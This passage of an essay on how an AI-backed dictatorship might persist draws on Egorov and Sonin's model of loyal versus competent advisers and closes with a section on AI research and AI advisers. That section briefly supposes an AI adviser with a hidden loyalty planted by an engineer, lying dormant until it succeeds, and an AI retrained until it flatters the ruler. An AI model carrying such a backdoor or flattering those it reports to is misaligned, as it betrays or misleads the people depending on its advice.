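A regime could also fail because nobody competent would tell its ruler the truth. Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026) models how repression and bad advice reinforce each other. A ruler doesn't know whether he is in danger, so he hires an adviser to find out and chooses how competent that adviser is. If the adviser warns him, he takes precautions, which are burdensome but always save him. An adviser who believes the ruler is in danger can still tell him that all is well. If the danger is real, the ruler falls and the opposition rewards the adviser, but if it isn't, the ruler survives, discovers the lie and punishes the adviser.

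A competent adviser is more tempted to lie because he is surer of what he has seen. In an example with invented numbers, the ruler is in real danger in one challenge out of five. An adviser earns 1 if he is honest and loses 3 if the ruler catches him lying. The opposition's reward varies and averages 1.5, with small rewards more likely than large ones. The ruler loses 1 by taking precautions.

| | Expert | Mediocre adviser |
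|---|---|---|
| Reads the situation correctly | 95% | 80% |
| Chance that a danger he sees is real | 83% | 50% |
| Lies if the reward is above | 1.8 | 5 |
| Ruler's chance of falling in each challenge | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| How often the ruler takes precautions | 16% | 31% |
| Ruler's average cost if losing office costs him 6 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Ruler's average cost if losing office costs him 12 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

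The ruler hires the expert if losing office would reduce his payoff by 6. If the loss would be 12, he hires the mediocre adviser, who is wrong more often but rarely betrays him.

In the model, a ruler who has executed rivals chooses more loyal but less able advisers, and so makes more mistakes. The winner of each power struggle decides whether to execute the loser. An execution makes a challenge in the next period less likely, but it gives the winner a reputation for killing his rivals. If he later loses, the new ruler will fear his return and will probably kill him. He therefore has more to lose from being overthrown, so he puts more weight on loyalty when he chooses advisers.

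Not every dictatorship has to go this way. Egorov and Sonin show that rulers can always fall into the repressive pattern, because someone who expects to be killed anyway has no reason to show mercy. But in some conditions a milder pattern is also possible, in which winners spare losers and can risk having good advisers. In nineteenth-century Mexico, 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once, so their successors had let them live.

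A machine force could make the problem worse. In the model, more effective repression means that rulers spare their rivals in fewer circumstances, and it leads rulers who use repression to hire less competent advisers. But repression in the model can delay the next challenge by only one period, so the model can't represent machines that prevent challenges for decades. A ruler who was that safe might not care whether his advisers were secretly in touch with an opposition.

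The model also explains bad government better than it explains the fall of regimes. In the example, the ruler hires the mediocre adviser because doing so makes the ruler less likely to fall in each challenge. The harm comes from needless precautions and poor decisions on other matters. Egorov and Sonin's examples of such decisions include Russia's entry into the First World War, Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, Argentina's invasion of the Falklands and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait.

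Nearly all of these mistakes were wars. A government without foreign rivals can't lose a war of conquest, so it would avoid the kind of mistake that has most often destroyed dictators. Egorov and Sonin's main peacetime example is Mao's Great Leap Forward, which caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Mao nearly lost his political dominance, but the regime survived. A world state could make mistakes on that scale repeatedly and remain in power.

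### Keeping the machines running

A regime that depends on machines can't survive a decline that ends the production of spare parts, but making those parts doesn't always require new knowledge. Tokugawa gunsmiths made matchlock guns of much the same design for two centuries, and these were good enough against peasants.

But people can lose knowledge if they don't use it. In the 2000s, American weapons engineers found they no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a secret material in some nuclear warheads. The factory had closed, few records survived and most of the staff had retired. When the engineers remade Fogbank, it didn't work properly at first, because the original process had depended on an impurity that nobody had noticed.

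Practice preserves skills better than storage does. Japanese carpenters have rebuilt the shrine at Ise about every twenty years for some 1,300 years, with a few interruptions, so each generation learns by working with the last. A regime could likewise build new robots every year, even if it had enough, to preserve the skills needed to make them.

Making armed robots and their chips takes many more skills than building a wooden shrine. Suppose the regime needs 1,000 specialised skills, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of dying out in a given year. It would lose about one every ten years, or 100 over a thousand years, and would have to rediscover each lost skill before its stock of parts ran out. The regime could therefore manage without new inventions, but it would still need people or machines that can solve unfamiliar problems.

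Those people would worry the ruler for the same reason his other engineers would. The regime's opponents would also be learning, and if the machines' software never changed, any flaw they found would stay useful forever. A stagnant regime would have to stop its subjects from experimenting while keeping enough experimenters of its own, much as the shoguns kept a few scholars who could read Dutch.

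### Research and reports from AI

AI might let a ruler keep research going without giving researchers freedom. Economists usually hold that censorship and surveillance harm innovation, because scientists can't exchange ideas or choose their own questions. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, accepted this in general but suggested that AI could be an exception. Authoritarian governments collect huge amounts of data by watching people and can pass it to companies that train AI. Better AI then improves the surveillance, which yields more data. *AI-tocracy* found that Chinese police contracts helped firms develop new products. Karpa and colleagues left open whether this advantage would outweigh the harm from censorship. They thought the answer would depend on whether progress in AI came mainly from new ideas or from more data.

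At the time, China published more research papers on AI than any other country, but produced only about as much high-quality applied work as Germany or Britain. Chinese companies have since built some of the strongest AI models that anyone can download. They trained the language models mostly on text and computer code, so footage from police cameras probably contributed little. Their success shows that censorship doesn't prevent advanced research, but they also drew heavily on work published by foreigners, a source that a world state would not have.

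If AI could do research by itself, the ruler would not need foreigners or free scientists. He could let the AI read banned books in a sealed laboratory, and unlike a scientist, it would not leave the country. AI research would also weaken the political replacement effect, since discoveries that belonged only to the ruler would create no new class of businessmen. If he kept most discoveries secret and used them only to fix problems as they arose, the country would look stagnant to ordinary people, but its government could still learn.

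However, the ruler couldn't order only safe discoveries. A method for making cheaper batteries might also help rebels build drones, and he would need someone who could recognise this before he used it. If he left that judgement to AI as well, he would have nobody to check it.

Second, AI could report to the ruler without fear or ambition. In the example from Egorov and Sonin, suppose an AI adviser reads the situation correctly 95% of the time and never lies. The ruler's chance of falling in each challenge drops to 1%. If losing office counts as a loss of 12, his average loss is about 0.35, compared with 0.86 with the mediocre adviser. He would no longer have to choose between loyalty and competence, so repression would stop worsening the advice he receives.

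A hidden loyalty in the AI could undo this advantage. If there is a 5% chance that an engineer has planted one, the ruler's chance of falling in the first challenge is still only about 2%, lower than with either human adviser. But a planted loyalty could stay in place until it succeeded, so over a long reign it would add nearly the full 5% to the ruler's chance of falling. Egorov and Sonin find that advisers are harder to tempt when the ruler has two, because a betrayal succeeds only if both lie. A ruler could copy this by using two AI systems from separate suppliers.

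An honest AI would also need accurate information. Karpa and colleagues point out that a government that censors everything comes to depend on what its local officials and security services choose to tell it. China's censors have partly avoided this by leaving much criticism online and deleting mainly the posts that might lead to protests. AI could read all of that criticism, but people who know the government reads everything have reason to write what it wants to hear. Cameras would record whether people turned up for work, but not whether they would join an uprising.

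The ruler could also ruin a good AI adviser himself. If he has his engineers retrain it whenever it reports bad news, they will gradually teach it to flatter him, and he will have chosen agreeable advice over accurate advice, as he might have with human advisers. Or he could ignore it. The dictator in Egorov and Sonin's model always follows the advice he gets, but by their account, before the invasion of Ukraine, Putin disregarded military and foreign-policy experts who did not fully support it. A more accurate forecast from a machine might not have changed his mind.
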